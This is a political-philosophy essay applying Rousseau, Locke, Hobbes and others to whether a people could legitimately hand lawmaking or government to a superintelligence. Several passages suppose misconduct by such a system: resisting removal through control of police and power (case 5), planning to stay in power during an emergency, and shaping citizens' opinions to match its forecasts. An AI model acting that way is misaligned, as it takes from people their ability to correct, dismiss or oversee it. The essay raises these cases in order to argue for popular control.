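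Locke's argument also protects the minority, because nobody has arbitrary power over other people's lives, so nobody can give it away. Rousseau's argument applies even to a ruler whose power is not arbitrary in Locke's sense, as long as the people has promised simply to obey it. A surrender would be valid only if every citizen agreed, and each would then be submitting as a private person. Rousseau considers whether one person can do that in his argument about slavery.

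Most authorizations would require less than simple obedience. A people that lets a system run its ports but can dismiss it has not dissolved itself. But Rousseau also says in book I, chapter 7, that the Sovereign cannot alienate any part of itself. A people could not permanently give up its say over criminal law, for instance, even if it kept control of everything else. Colón-Ríos (2017) explains in *Rousseau, Theorist of Constituent Power* that Rousseau's people can set up any form of government but can never give away its ultimate power to make law.

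### What total obedience gives in return

Grotius had argued that a people may enslave itself because an individual may. Rousseau replies in book I, chapter 4, that a man who sells himself at least gets his keep, whereas a king gets his living from his subjects. The subjects may get peace, but the king's wars, his greed and his ministers' harassment can harm them more than their own quarrels did. Rousseau adds that peace alone does not make a condition desirable, since people also live peacefully in dungeons.

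These complaints are about a bad bargain, and a superintelligence might offer a good one. It might grow the food, cure most diseases and prevent wars, while needing very little from its subjects. If Rousseau objected only that absolute rulers take more from their subjects than they give, his objection would not apply to a sufficiently generous ruler.

Rousseau also objects to the form of the agreement. He calls a contract that gives one side absolute authority and demands unlimited obedience from the other "empty and contradictory". If everything a slave has belongs to his master, then any right the slave has against the master also belongs to the master, who cannot have a right against himself. A people that gave a superintelligence everything would therefore have no right to anything the system provided in return. The system could supply free medicine for forty years and then stop without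 breaking any obligation.

One could answer that a reliable benefit matters more than a right to it. People move to a sunny valley without any right to the sunshine, and nobody thinks them foolish. If the system were certain to keep supplying medicine, its subjects might not care whether it owed them any.

This would show that submitting was prudent, but an authorization is supposed to create a duty to obey. The people in the valley owe the sun nothing and may leave when they like. Similarly, people would have a reason to follow a superintelligence while its rule benefited them, but those benefits would not give it a right to command a farmer who preferred to do without them.

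The grant could give citizens a right to the benefits. It might require the system to supply medicine, and let citizens dismiss it if it stopped doing so. Both sides would then have obligations, but the citizens would no longer owe unlimited obedience. This objection therefore does not apply to case 4, where the people can remove the system for breaching its terms.

Rousseau's second objection, in the same chapter, is moral. "To renounce liberty is to renounce being a man", he writes, because removing all liberty from someone's will removes all morality from his acts. He therefore thinks that nothing could compensate a person who renounces everything. Even a cure for cancer would not replace the ability to act on one's own judgment of right and wrong.

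The objection is strong against a promise to do anything the ruler commands, but weaker against a promise to obey a ruler who leaves people some choices. Subjects of absolute kings still kept their word or cheated their neighbours, and we can praise or blame them for it. A superintelligence that set taxes and speed limits would leave its subjects at least as much room for moral choice.

In book I, chapter 8, Rousseau describes a more demanding kind of liberty, moral liberty, which consists in obeying a law that we prescribe to ourselves. By that standard, any law that came from a machine alone would take some liberty from people, even if the law were harmless. But he mentions moral liberty only briefly, says that the philosophical meaning of liberty is not his subject there, and does not use the idea in his argument against slavery.

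### Ellerman on responsibility

David Ellerman gives a modern version of the argument about morality in *Inalienable Rights*. Robert Nozick would let people transfer their rights of self-government to a protective association that would then rule in its own name. Ellerman replies that such a contract is invalid because nobody can carry it out.

If I lend you my shovel, I transfer its use to you. You decide what to do with it, and you are responsible if you dig up somebody's water pipe. But if I agree to be your instrument, I still have to move my own arms. I can do what you tell me, but I cannot make you the only one responsible for it. Everyone recognizes that a hired criminal is still responsible for the crime. Courts in the American slave states recognized this about slaves too. An Alabama court held that slaves were things in civil matters but persons when they committed crimes.

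According to Ellerman, someone who sells himself agrees to be treated as a thing, or as a person without full capacity, while remaining a responsible adult. The law can only count his obedience as a transfer and pretend that he has kept the bargain. Ellerman treats a people's submission to a ruler as a collective version of this contract. Ellerman (2024) also discusses coverture, the form of marriage in which a wife lost her separate legal personality. Democratic countries abolished it even though it rested on consent.

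This version of the argument does not depend on how much the ruler offers in return or how long the contract lasts, so a superintelligence could not answer it by offering more benefits or a shorter term. Suppose the system orders a town clerk to strike 400 families off a housing list because of their religion. If she does it, she is responsible, even if a referendum told her to obey.

The argument also applies to ordinary jobs, and Ellerman accepts this. He thinks an employment contract rents out a person and is invalid for the same reason as a slavery contract. Burczak (2021), reviewing Ellerman's work, describes its goal as universal self-employment. Most people think a baker may work for wages, so they will suspect that one of the argument's premises is wrong.

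The argument probably errs in assuming that a promise to obey must transfer responsibility. The baker promises to follow instructions within limits, and he can keep that promise while remaining responsible for his actions. Ellerman himself says that one person can agree to cooperate with another by doing what the other says. A people could make the same promise to a superintelligence.

Ellerman's argument does support a narrower conclusion, that there is good reason to treat a promise of unlimited obedience as void. Since the clerk remains responsible, no vote can excuse her for carrying out a wicked order, and the promise would require her to commit wrongs that she would still have to answer for. But she could promise to follow lawful orders and refuse the rest, as public officials usually do.

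The argument also has little bearing on powers the system could use without human help. A people can transfer control of a dam, much as a person can lend a shovel. If the superintelligence then opened the gates itself, no citizen would be acting as its instrument.

### Constitutions that bind the people

If a people can never bind itself, then entrenched constitutions also seem hard to justify. Many constitutions protect rights such as free speech by making them harder to change than ordinary laws. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert 2017) describes entrenchment as a matter of degree, from provisional to permanent. On Rousseau's principle, it might seem that a bare majority could abolish free speech in a single vote. That would be a serious objection to using the principle to argue against rule by a superintelligence.

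Rousseau dealt with this problem in *Considerations on the Government of Poland*. The *liberum veto* allowed a single member of the Polish parliament to stop it from acting. Rousseau wanted to abolish the veto for ordinary business but keep it for a few fundamental laws. He argued that no law could be irrevocable, but that a people could require the same formalities for repealing a law as for adopting it. He called this "the only chain with which we can bind the future". For other decisions he suggested smaller majorities, such as three-quarters for legislation and a bare majority for elections, though he offered these figures only as an illustration.

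On this view, a people can keep a rule for centuries as long as it remains free to repeal it. Schwartzberg (2003), in *Rousseau on Fundamental Law*, argues that such laws help to constitute the Sovereign or improve its capacity to act, and do not constrain its will. Without a rule about who may vote and how to count the votes, for example, nobody could say what the people had decided. Colón-Ríos similarly argues that Rousseau's Sovereign can give a constitution any content but must act through lawful procedures.

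The reply is less convincing for a rule of unanimity, which lets one deputy keep a law in force against the wishes of all the others. It is hard to see how such a rule improves their capacity to act. Colón-Ríos points out that Rousseau does not say whether a simple majority could legitimately require a larger majority for later decisions. But if repeal requires only the same formalities as adoption, a 51 percent vote could not install a superintelligence that only a 90 percent vote could remove.

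The fixed-term appointment in case 3 does not bind the people's future will, as long as removing the system is no harder than appointing it. A fixed term is not enough by itself. Rousseau recalls the decemvirs, ten Roman officials whom the people elected for one year and kept for a second, and who then tried to hold on to power by forbidding the assemblies to meet. Whether anyone but the people can make its laws, even for a day, depends on Rousseau's separate argument about representation.

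His remedy, in book III, chapter 18, is to hold assemblies on fixed dates, without anyone having to summon them. Each would begin with a vote on whether to keep the present form of government, and then a vote on whether to keep the same people in charge of it. A superintelligence that prevented such a meeting would openly be breaking the law.

Case 4 lets the people remove a permanent system only if it breaches its terms. Locke could accept this, since he thought a people that had granted power permanently could take it back only for misconduct. Rousseau could not, because he held that even a hereditary monarchy is only a "provisional form" until the people decide otherwise. He advises against changing a government that is compatible with the public good, but he calls this a maxim of policy, not a rule of right. On his view, the people in case 4 would therefore have to be free to dismiss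 the system simply because they had changed their minds.

Rousseau would also have a practical worry about a permanent system. He thought Poland was free because the nation renewed its rights between one king's death and the next king's election. He even said an elected king with absolute powers would be better for Poland than a hereditary king with almost none. A superintelligence that never left office would give the people no such break between rulers, so they would have to create one by voting regularly on whether to keep it.

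The terms in case 5 are the same, but in practice nobody can remove the system. Albert says that a constitution can give citizens the key to their handcuffs, but in case 5 the key does not work. This is worse than a constitution that declares itself unamendable because, unlike a document, a superintelligence that controlled the police and the electricity supply could resist people who decided to replace it.

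Rousseau's reply on entrenchment works only if the people is free to repeal what it keeps. In case 5 the people never gave up its right to repeal the grant, which arguably satisfies his rule about the future. But if it cannot remove the system, its continued obedience no longer shows what it wills. In book I, chapter 3, Rousseau says that yielding to force is an act of necessity, not of will, and creates no duty.

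The people would also have a master. Rousseau says in book II, chapter 1 that once a master exists "there is no longer a Sovereign", so he would reject case 5 even if the system served the common good perfectly. Good engineering might ensure that the people never had reason to dismiss the system, but they would still be unable to dismiss it even if they wanted to.

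## Rousseau's argument that the will cannot be represented, and rulers that estimate it

In book III, chapter 15 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argues that nobody can represent a people's will, even for a short time. On this view, a people may not let a superintelligence make its laws, even if the people can dismiss the system whenever it likes and so has not given its will away.

### "Either the same, or other"

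Rousseau argues that sovereignty lies in the general will, and that a will cannot be represented because it is "either the same, or other", with nothing in between. A deputy can convey what the people has already decided, but if he votes on his own judgment, the will he expresses is his own. Deputies are therefore only stewards who cannot make final decisions, and a law that the people has not ratified in person is void. On this view, the English are free only while they are electing a parliament.

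Rousseau's standard for a people's laws is stricter than the one that applies when people ordinarily let others decide for them. A woman going abroad can give her brother a general power of attorney, and a contract he signs then binds her, although she has never read it. The law of contract binds her without treating her brother's choice as her own. Rousseau requires more because the social compact was meant to leave each member obeying himself alone, and citizens who live under their deputies' decisions are obeying their deputies. His argument depends on that aim. Hobbes required only that subjects should have authorized their ruler, and nothing in Rousseau's chapter would force him to require more.

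If Rousseau is right, case 3 fails, even though the system serves for a fixed term and the people can remove it. English voters could also remove their representatives at the next election, but he says they were slaves until then. Each of the system's proposals would need a popular vote to become law, which would make the arrangement case 1.

### What a people can hand over

Rousseau still allows a people to transmit its power, though not its will. In book III, chapter 1, he explains that a free act needs both the will to do it and the strength to carry it out. A paralysed man who wants to run will stay where he is, and so will a fit man who does not want to. In a state, the legislative power is the will and the executive power is the strength. The people must keep the legislative power, but it can and should let others represent it in the executive. It does this by a commission, which it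 may limit, change or withdraw whenever it pleases.

A superintelligence with such a commission could do a great deal. Rousseau holds that a law must come from everyone and apply to everyone, so decisions about particular people and events belong to the government. He counts even declaring war and making peace as applications of the law (book II, chapter 2). He also says the Sovereign can give someone the power to condemn criminals, although it cannot use that power itself (book II, chapter 5).

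The system could sometimes overrule a majority without opposing the general will. If citizens voted to exile a particular banker, they would be acting as magistrates, not as the Sovereign, because the general will "cannot pronounce on a man or a fact". If the law left such cases to the system, it could refuse to exile him. The citizens could respond by changing the law or dismissing the system.

In book III, chapter 11, Rousseau compares the legislative power to the heart and the executive to the brain. He says a man can live with a paralysed brain but dies when his heart stops. On this comparison, extraordinary intelligence would qualify a system for the executive, which is subordinate to the legislative power.

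In book III, chapter 13, Rousseau says that the people should hold assemblies on fixed dates, and should meet more often when their government is stronger. He points out that the Romans met almost every week. A superintelligence would be stronger than any government he knew, so by his rule its subjects would have to vote very often, although many might have appointed it to avoid that work.

Rousseau adds in chapter 14 that the government loses all authority while the people are assembled. This would be hard to arrange if the system ran the hospitals and the railways. Human staff would have to take over for the day, or the machinery would have to run on standing orders the people had approved. The interruption would also be a useful test, since a country that could not manage one day without the system would know it was close to case 5.

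### A sovereign that seldom acts

A people that met only once in thirty years might still be sovereign. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes argued that a people that elected a king for life stayed sovereign throughout his reign if it had fixed a time and place to meet after his death. The king had only the use of its power, and the people remained sovereign between meetings just as a king remains king while he sleeps. If the people had made no arrangement to meet again, it was no longer a body that could own anything, and the king became sovereign.

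The historian Richard Tuck took the title of his book *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) from this comparison, and he finds a similar idea in Rousseau. *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty* (McKay 2023) explains that, on Tuck's reading, Rousseau wants citizens to vote on fundamental matters and leave the rest to their agents. The votes might come decades apart.

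Tuck's reading would narrow the ban on representation. A people could ratify a constitution and then let a superintelligence write the tax code and building regulations under it, which would come close to case 3. Rousseau's text gives this reading only limited support. He says that every law needs ratification, and in book II, chapter 12 he includes civil and criminal laws as well as fundamental ones. He could ask citizens to ratify them all because he thought a well-governed state needed very few laws. McKay also notes that the French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre at first accepted the idea of a sleeping people but later turned against it, citing Rousseau's warnings about representative government.

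Even if Tuck is right, Hobbes's condition still applies, and the people keeps its sovereignty only if it can meet again without its ruler's permission. A people that needs permission may soon lose its power, as the French chambers did in 1940, when Pétain adjourned them and decreed that they could meet again only if he called them.

### A dictator who can silence the laws

Rousseau lets a people grant more power in an emergency. Laws cannot foresee everything, he says in book IV, chapter 6, and their procedures take time that a crisis may not allow. If a more active government can deal with the danger, the state concentrates power in one or two members of the government and the laws stay in force. If the laws stand in the way, the state appoints a dictator, who silences them and suspends the sovereign authority for a moment, and who "can do anything, except make laws." Unlike Grotius, Rousseau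 does not treat a dictator as sovereign. He says a dictator dominates the legislative power without representing it.

Case 7, in which the system may suspend laws but not make them, gives a superintelligence almost exactly the office of Rousseau's dictator. Rousseau would also require that the country's existence be at stake and that the term be very short, with no extension. In Rome one of the consuls named the dictator, so the system should not be able to declare the emergency that brings it to power.

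Suspending laws is closer to making them than Rousseau assumes. If the system suspends the law against detention without trial, the police may lock up anyone they like. Nobody has made a new law, but people are living under a very different rule. A system that could choose among ten thousand laws, and suspend each one in any district for any number of hours, could produce almost any set of rules through suspensions alone. A constitution could reduce this danger by listing the laws the system may suspend and requiring each suspension to apply to everyone.

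Rousseau also relied on dictators being slow. Roman dictators served for six months, and he says they had time to deal with the emergency but none "to think of further projects". A superintelligence could organize flood relief and plan how to stay in power in the same afternoon. He also thought that a dictator could not endanger Rome from within, because the capital was weak and the real threat came from armies abroad. A ruler who controlled a modern country's police and communications would not be weak in this way. Case 7 is legitimate on Rousseau's principles, but his reasons for thinking dictatorship safe do not apply to a superintelligence.

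### An objection of principle or of circumstance

Rousseau also complains in Chapter 15 that citizens become rich and idle, and pay others to fight and attend meetings for them. They end up with "soldiers to enslave their country and representatives to sell it". These complaints don't depend on the nature of the will. If they were his whole case, a superintelligence that nobody could bribe might make an acceptable representative.

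In *Rousseau's Critique of Representative Sovereignty*, Douglass (2013) argues that Rousseau objected to representative sovereignty on principle, though he says many readers think the objections were merely pragmatic. He reads Rousseau as answering Hobbes, and as arguing that representative sovereignty violates both the sovereignty of the people and the moral equality of citizens. A legislator who decides for other people has a power over them that they do not have over him. A machine that made the laws would have this power over everyone, and the inequality would remain even if the machine were honest.

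Other scholars find Rousseau less hostile to representation than the chapter suggests. Marini (1967), in *Popular Sovereignty but Representative Government*, attributes support for both to him. This is compatible with Douglass's view, since officials can represent the people in carrying out laws even if nobody can represent the people in making them.

In *The Evolution of Rousseau's View of Representative Government*, Fralin (1978) raises a greater difficulty, arguing that Rousseau was ambivalent about representation because he was deeply ambivalent about ordinary citizens' political abilities. Such doubts might lead him to welcome someone abler deciding in their place. But they are also a reason to help citizens decide, and Rousseau gives that job to a lawgiver who drafts laws but has no right to enact them.

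In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau accepted that a large state can legislate only through deputies. As McKay describes the plan, deputies would serve short terms, which would make them more expensive to corrupt. They would also have to follow their instructions exactly and give a strict account to the people who had sent them. Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, explains that a mandate of this kind lets an agent take specified actions but does not delegate the principal's will to decide. On this reading, Rousseau allowed deputies without giving up his principle that the will cannot be represented. McKay also reports Douglass's stricter view that Rousseau could not consistently endorse even instructed deputies, because they would have more legislative power than other citizens.

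A machine could be a very good deputy of the Polish kind, since it would not forget its instructions or sell its vote. But superintelligence would be of little use in this job, because the system would have to ask the people whenever its instructions did not cover a question. If it used its own superior judgment instead, it would substitute its will for theirs.

### The general will as a decision and as a fact

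In case 6 the system enacts what it predicts the people would will, without asking them. Rousseau says that a will is either the same or another. The system's defenders can argue that if its prediction is exact, the predicted will is the same as the people's, and so the system meets his demand.

Whether this works depends partly on what the general will is. Bertram (2012), in *Rousseau's Legacy in Two Conceptions of the General Will*, finds two ideas of it in *The Social Contract*. In one, the general will is whatever the sovereign people decides when it legislates together, and in the other, it is a fact about the society that the people's actual decisions may or may not reflect. Bertram allows that the two may be reconcilable within Rousseau's work, but thinks a tension remains. Hatch (2024) describes a similar split between interpreters who define the general will by a voting procedure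 and those who define it by the common good.

If the general will is a decision, the system in case 6 has nothing to detect, because the people has not decided yet. The system can predict the decision, but even an accurate prediction does not amount to the people deciding.

Case 6 is easier to defend if the general will is a fact about the common good. Rousseau says in book II, chapter 3 that a people always wants its own good but does not always see what it is. In book IV, chapter 2, he describes voting as a way to find out. Citizens who vote on a law give their opinion on whether it agrees with the general will, which is also their own will, rather than on whether they like it. Those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken. He adds that they would not have been free if their mistaken opinion had won. A system with better judgment than the voters would then seem to make them freer.

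In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed an advanced AI that would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Rousseau's general will is similarly what remains after private interests cancel one another out. But Yudkowsky was proposing a goal to build into a machine for the sake of humanity as a whole, not a theory of who has the right to make a nation's laws.

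His proposal shows that case 6 leaves open whether the system should predict how people would vote now or how they would vote if they were better informed. Suppose voters would support a tax cut because they believe a false figure about the budget. A system that predicts how they would vote today enacts their mistake, while one that predicts how they would vote with the correct figure may enact a tax that nearly all of them now oppose. The more the system improves the voters it models, the less it predicts a decision that any real people would make. Rousseau knew that voters could be deceived, but his remedy was to give them "adequate information" before they voted.

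### Kim and Tallent on AI and the general will

Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, is hopeful about using AI to find the general will. Kim argues that majorities neglect minorities and parties mostly pursue their own interests, while an AI could gather opinions as a neutral third party and infer policies that everyone could accept. Kim's example is ROBAMA, a system that reportedly surveys more than 5,000 opinions a day. Kim even suggests that if data replaced the people's will in lawmaking, the AI that processed it could count as "a legitimate political power".

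Kim also warns, with good reason, that the data may be biased, that a few companies may control it, and that most people cannot check how an AI reaches its conclusions. Kim calls for AI that can explain its decisions, and says that people cannot let a machine they do not understand determine most people's lives.

A deeper problem with Kim's proposal is that opinion surveys mostly record private preferences, whereas Kim insists that the general will is neither a sum of those preferences nor a fact that anyone can observe. A system could learn from five million messages about bus fares that passengers want cheaper tickets, but the messages alone could not tell it whether cheaper tickets would be better for the community than repairing the schools. To answer that, it would need a view of the common good, which somebody would have to choose. Kim also agrees with Rousseau that citizens are free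 only if they take part in forming the general will, and explaining a finished law to them, however clearly, does not let them take part in making it.

Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, is more worried about what AI is already doing to the general will. He argues that it moves public debate onto private platforms, makes people's practices more individual, weakens their personal and collective will, and risks technological despotism. He recommends education and media coverage about AI, platforms for public participation, and a public say in decisions about AI.

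If Tallent is right about the erosion of the will, accurate predictions would be less reassuring than they seem. A system that influenced what citizens read and discussed could bring their opinions into line with its forecasts. Every forecast might then be correct, but the people would be agreeing with the system's will after it had shaped their own.

### How often a majority is right

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the case for trusting majorities an exact form in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and that the voters judge independently. With an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is:

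P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term gives the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those *k* voters. If each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right only about 51.5 percent of the time, but the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74 percent of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98 percent.

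This is because the correct side's expected lead grows faster with the number of voters than the effect of chance does. Among 1,001 such voters, the correct side leads by 20 votes on average, but chance typically moves the lead by about 32, so the wrong side often wins. Among 10,001, the average lead is 200 votes and chance typically moves it by about 100. For the same reason, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each is right slightly less than half the time. If each is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right about 26 percent of the time among 1,001 voters and about 2 percent among 10,001.

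Bertram reports that some commentators see the theorem foreshadowed in book II, chapter 3 of *The Social Contract*, but considers the connection tenuous. Rousseau does share Condorcet's concern with independence. He wants each citizen to "think only his own thoughts", and warns that once factions form there are only as many votes as there are factions. Such factions would make the majority less reliable. If the 10,001 voters formed eleven blocs of nearly equal size, each voting as one, the majority would be right only about 53 percent of the time. If all the voters followed one adviser who was right 51 percent of the time, the majority would also be right 51 percent of the time.

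None of this gives a people a reason to forbid case 6 on principle. If the theorem's conditions held in a country of millions, the majority would almost never be wrong, but a system that always reached the same answer as the majority would do as well and save voters the trouble of voting. If voters did slightly worse than chance, their majority would almost always be wrong, and a system that was right 60 percent of the time would be far more accurate. Someone who defends voting only because majorities are accurate has to give it up if a system is more accurate.

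Doubts about the system's accuracy would still be a good practical reason to keep voting. The obvious way to check a forecast of how people would vote is to hold a vote, which case 6 eliminates. A cautious state might put every fiftieth law to a referendum and compare the result with the forecast. A long run of correct forecasts would show that the system was reliable, but the people would still not have voted on the other forty-nine laws in every fifty.

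### What a correct forecast leaves out

Rousseau has a better reason to reject case 6. He defines law as the declaration of the general will and reserves that declaration for the assembled people, so a true belief about what the general will requires is not yet a law. In book IV, chapter 1, he says that the rules of an assembly should ensure that members always put the question to the general will, with "the answer always given by it", but nobody puts the question in case 6.

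Medical consent works in a similar way. A surgeon may be certain that her patient would agree to an operation, but she still has to ask him if he is awake. If he arrives unconscious and bleeding, she may act on what he would probably say. Rousseau makes a similar exception for the dictator. When the state is about to perish, he says, there is no doubt about the general will, because the people's first intention is that the state should survive. Even with this certainty about what the people want, Rousseau does not let the dictator make laws. He therefore rejects the assumption that case 6 requires, that knowing what a people wills gives a ruler the right to legislate for it.

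Rousseau does describe an official, the censor, who declares public opinion about honour and morals without holding a vote (book IV, chapter 7). The censor's decisions have no force when they depart from that opinion. Rousseau cites a French royal edict that called men cowards for bringing seconds to a duel. It ended the practice because it anticipated what the public was about to think. Later edicts called duelling itself cowardly, but the public ignored them because it had already made up its mind. A forecasting system could safely hold a similar office. It would publish its forecast of what the people would decide, and they could adopt or ignore it.

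A defender of case 6 can reply that majority rule has the same defect. Citizens who lose a vote live under a law they opposed, but Rousseau still calls them free. It seems odd to deny this freedom to citizens whose laws are exactly the ones they would have chosen.

The best answer relies on the equality that Douglass emphasizes. Citizens who lose a vote have had the same say as everyone else and may win the next one. In case 6 no citizen has any say, and the system's judgment prevails every time. Bertram quotes Rousseau's remark in *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764) that liberty consists less in doing what you will than in "not being subject to the will of another". By that standard, people in case 6 would not be free even if they got what they wanted every day.

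This answer will not persuade someone who values self-government only for its results. Such a person would not object to a perfect forecast, and Rousseau does not prove that they should. He shows what follows if people have a claim to make their own laws, whether or not they make them well.

### Silence as consent

Rousseau leaves one way for laws to have authority without a new vote. In book II, chapter 1, he says the commands of rulers can pass for the general will as long as the people is free to oppose them and does not. In book III, chapter 11, he says a people tacitly confirms every law that it could repeal but leaves in force. Suppose the system in case 6 enacts its forecasts as laws, but the people can repeal any of them. If a law stands for five years without objection, one could argue that the people has accepted it.

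The two passages support this less than they seem to. Chapter 11 deals with old laws, which remain in force because the people declared them and never revoked them. Book II, chapter 1 deals with rulers' commands, which could be executive orders, such as an order to close a harbour. Neither passage clearly allows silence to enact a law the people has never voted on, and the chapter on representation seems to rule this out. Still, a defender could reasonably read the broad phrase "pass for general wills" to include new laws.

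Even on that generous reading, the people must be free to object. In book III, chapter 18, Rousseau warns about a prince who prevents assemblies and then exploits "a silence he does not allow to be broken", counting everyone who is afraid to speak as a supporter. Under a superintelligence, silence could fail to show consent even if no one were intimidated. If it enacted three hundred laws a night, most citizens would never hear of the ones they failed to oppose. They might also stay silent about a law they hated because repealing it could cut off the water supply.

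Silence would be better evidence of consent if people knew about each law, had time to think about it, and could force a binding vote without the system's permission. McKay argues that Condorcet's "censure of the people", from his draft constitution of 1793, fits Rousseau's theory best. It would have let citizens start a popular vote to contest their representatives' decisions. Switzerland has a related procedure, in which 50,000 citizens can demand a referendum on a new federal law within 100 days of its publication.

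Scholars disagree about whether Rousseau would have approved. McKay cites Helena Rosenblatt's view that he opposed popular referendums, and Urbinati's view that he would have disliked votes that only strike down existing laws, because they delay legislation without creating any. But a people that used such a procedure would come much closer to ratifying its laws than the people in case 6. The system might publish ten proposals a year, wait a hundred days, and hold a vote on any that enough citizens challenged. Officials outside its control would have to collect the signatures and count the votes.

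Holding a vote does not guarantee this freedom either. In Napoleon Bonaparte's plebiscites, as McKay describes them, voters signed their names in the yes or no column of a register, so his officials could see who had voted against him.

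## Rousseau's lawgiver and the standing of a superior intelligence

In book II, chapter 6 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau writes that a people always wills its own good but does not always see it. For example, a town that is short of houses may freely vote to build on its flood plain. The voters want to be safe as well as housed, but they have not thought about the river. Someone has to get them to weigh the obvious benefit of new houses against the danger of a flood they haven't foreseen.

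Rousseau doubts that a "blind multitude" could design a whole system of laws without help. He therefore introduces the lawgiver, who drafts a people's laws when it founds its state. This office is the largest role his theory gives a superior mind, but it carries no right to command.

### An intelligence fit to write laws

Rousseau says in book II, chapter 7, that finding the best rules for a society would take "a superior intelligence" that saw all human passions and felt none of them. It would know our nature thoroughly without sharing it. Its happiness would not depend on us, yet it would be willing to attend to ours. It would be able to work in one century and enjoy the results in the next. He concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws."

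A superintelligence might come close to Rousseau's description of a superior intelligence. It could learn about people's passions from everything they have written, and it could wait a hundred years for a newly planted forest to mature. Its intelligence alone would not make it willing to care about human happiness. Locke's "God-like princes" likewise needed God's goodness as well as his wisdom. But its engineers might manage to give it that willingness too.

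Rousseau would still give a superintelligence no power. He says that whoever drafts the laws has, or should have, no right to enact them, and that the people cannot give up this right "even if it wishes". He also says that the lawgiver should not govern, because a man who controlled both the laws and the people under them would write laws to serve his own passions. Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's laws, resigned the throne before he began writing them. Most Greek towns asked foreigners to write their laws, and Rousseau's own city, Geneva, relied heavily on the French theologian John Calvin for its laws.

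The Roman decemvirs wrote laws and governed Rome at the same time. Rousseau notes that even they told the people that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent. But he also says Rome came close to destruction because it had put lawmaking authority and sovereign power in the same hands. Their example suggests that voting on every draft law would not make a people safe if the drafter also ran the police.

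Rousseau's theory allows a people to let a superintelligence draft its laws or carry them out, but not both. His reason for separating the two jobs concerns human passions, which a machine may lack, but even an administrator without passions can favour laws that make its work easier. A system that collected taxes, for example, might propose that everyone report their spending daily, simply because this would help it collect taxes accurately.

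### Why a draft needs a vote

Rousseau gives two reasons why the people cannot hand over the right to enact laws. Under the social compact, only the general will can bind individuals. And nobody can be sure that a particular will agrees with the general will until the people have voted on it freely.

A long record of good drafts would make the reason about certainty matter less, but the reason about what binds people would still apply. A lawyer may understand exactly how her client wants to leave his money, but the will she writes is not his and has no force until he signs it, even though his signature does not show that it is wise.

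In case 1, where the system drafts laws and the people vote on each one, the system has almost exactly the lawgiver's job, so Rousseau's principles allow it. But his lawgiver sets up the state and has no place in its constitution afterwards, whereas this system would go on drafting laws for as long as the state lasted. If nobody else could propose laws, the system would decide which proposals reached a vote. Citizens who wanted a four-day working week could reject every labour law that left it out and still never get one. To avoid this, they would need the right to propose laws and amend the system's drafts.

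### Whether superiority gives a right to rule

In book I, chapter 2 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau mocks the idea that natural superiority gives someone a right to rule without consent, an idea some people might apply to a sufficiently superior intelligence. According to the ancient philosopher Philo, the Roman emperor Caligula reasoned that rulers are superior by nature to their peoples, as a shepherd is to his flock. Rousseau remarks that Caligula could conclude equally well that kings were gods or that men were beasts.

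Rousseau can mock Caligula for comparing rulers to shepherds because Caligula was only a man. A superintelligence might really surpass people as far as a shepherd surpasses sheep, so its defenders could accept the comparison. But a shepherd's superiority explains only how he can control sheep. It doesn't show that he does so for their good, and he usually keeps them for wool and meat. Rousseau makes a similar point when he says that Grotius and Hobbes divide humanity into herds, each with a ruler who guards it in order to devour it.

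In book I, chapter 3, Rousseau makes a more general argument against the supposed right of the strongest. If strength gave a right to rule, anyone who became stronger than the ruler would take over that right, and the word "right" would add nothing to the fact of being strongest. The same argument applies to intelligence. If the most intelligent system had a right to rule, it would lose that right as soon as another laboratory released a more intelligent one, and citizens would need to compare the systems' test scores to know which one to obey.

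A defender could answer that intelligence, unlike strength, gives people a reason to comply, since an intelligent ruler's commands are more likely to be right. This is a good reason to take the ruler's advice, but it does not give the ruler a right to command. If a grandmaster tells a beginner to move his bishop, he would be foolish to ignore her, yet she has no right to move it for him.

At the end of book I, Rousseau says that the social compact makes people equal in right even though they may be unequal in strength or intelligence. A physicist and a man who cannot read have the same rights because they have made the same agreement. If a superintelligence could join that agreement, it would have one vote like everyone else. If it stayed outside, it would have only the authority the members gave it.

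The equality Rousseau describes comes from the social contract, so it does not settle what a being outside that agreement may do. In book I, chapter 4, he says that no man has natural authority over "his fellow". A superintelligence would not be anyone's fellow, so its defenders could say that this premise does not cover it. They would still have to explain where its right to rule came from, and Rousseau's argument about the right of the strongest shows that being superior is not enough.

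### Locke on species and rank

Locke thinks people are equal by nature, before they make any agreement. In section 4 of the *Second Treatise*, he says that creatures "of the same species and rank", born with the same advantages and faculties, should be equal, with none subject to another, unless God plainly appoints one of them to rule.

Locke explains in section 54 that he does not mean people are equal in every way. Age, virtue and ability may earn someone a higher place, but among human beings they give him no "jurisdiction or dominion" over others. Locke adds in section 70 that you may owe a wise man respect, but this gives him no right to make laws for you.

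But a superintelligence would not belong to our species, and one might think it ranked above us. Locke says in section 6 that people are not made for one another's use "as the inferior ranks of creatures are for ours". If people may use sheep because sheep rank below them, a being that ranked above people might seem entitled to use people.

Locke does not say this, and his religious premises count against it. He thinks that people belong to God, so even a superintelligence would not own them. Nor has God plainly appointed a machine to rule. Readers who reject these premises need another reply, because equality among humans does not show that a higher kind of being may not rule them.

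In section 63 of the Second Treatise, Locke grounds a man's freedom on his having enough reason to know the law he must govern himself by. Parents govern their children until they reach that point, which English law set at 21 or sometimes earlier (section 59), and people who never reach it stay under guardians (section 60). Because this test sets a minimum and does not compare one mind with another, an adult who passes it does not return to a child's status when someone more intelligent comes along.

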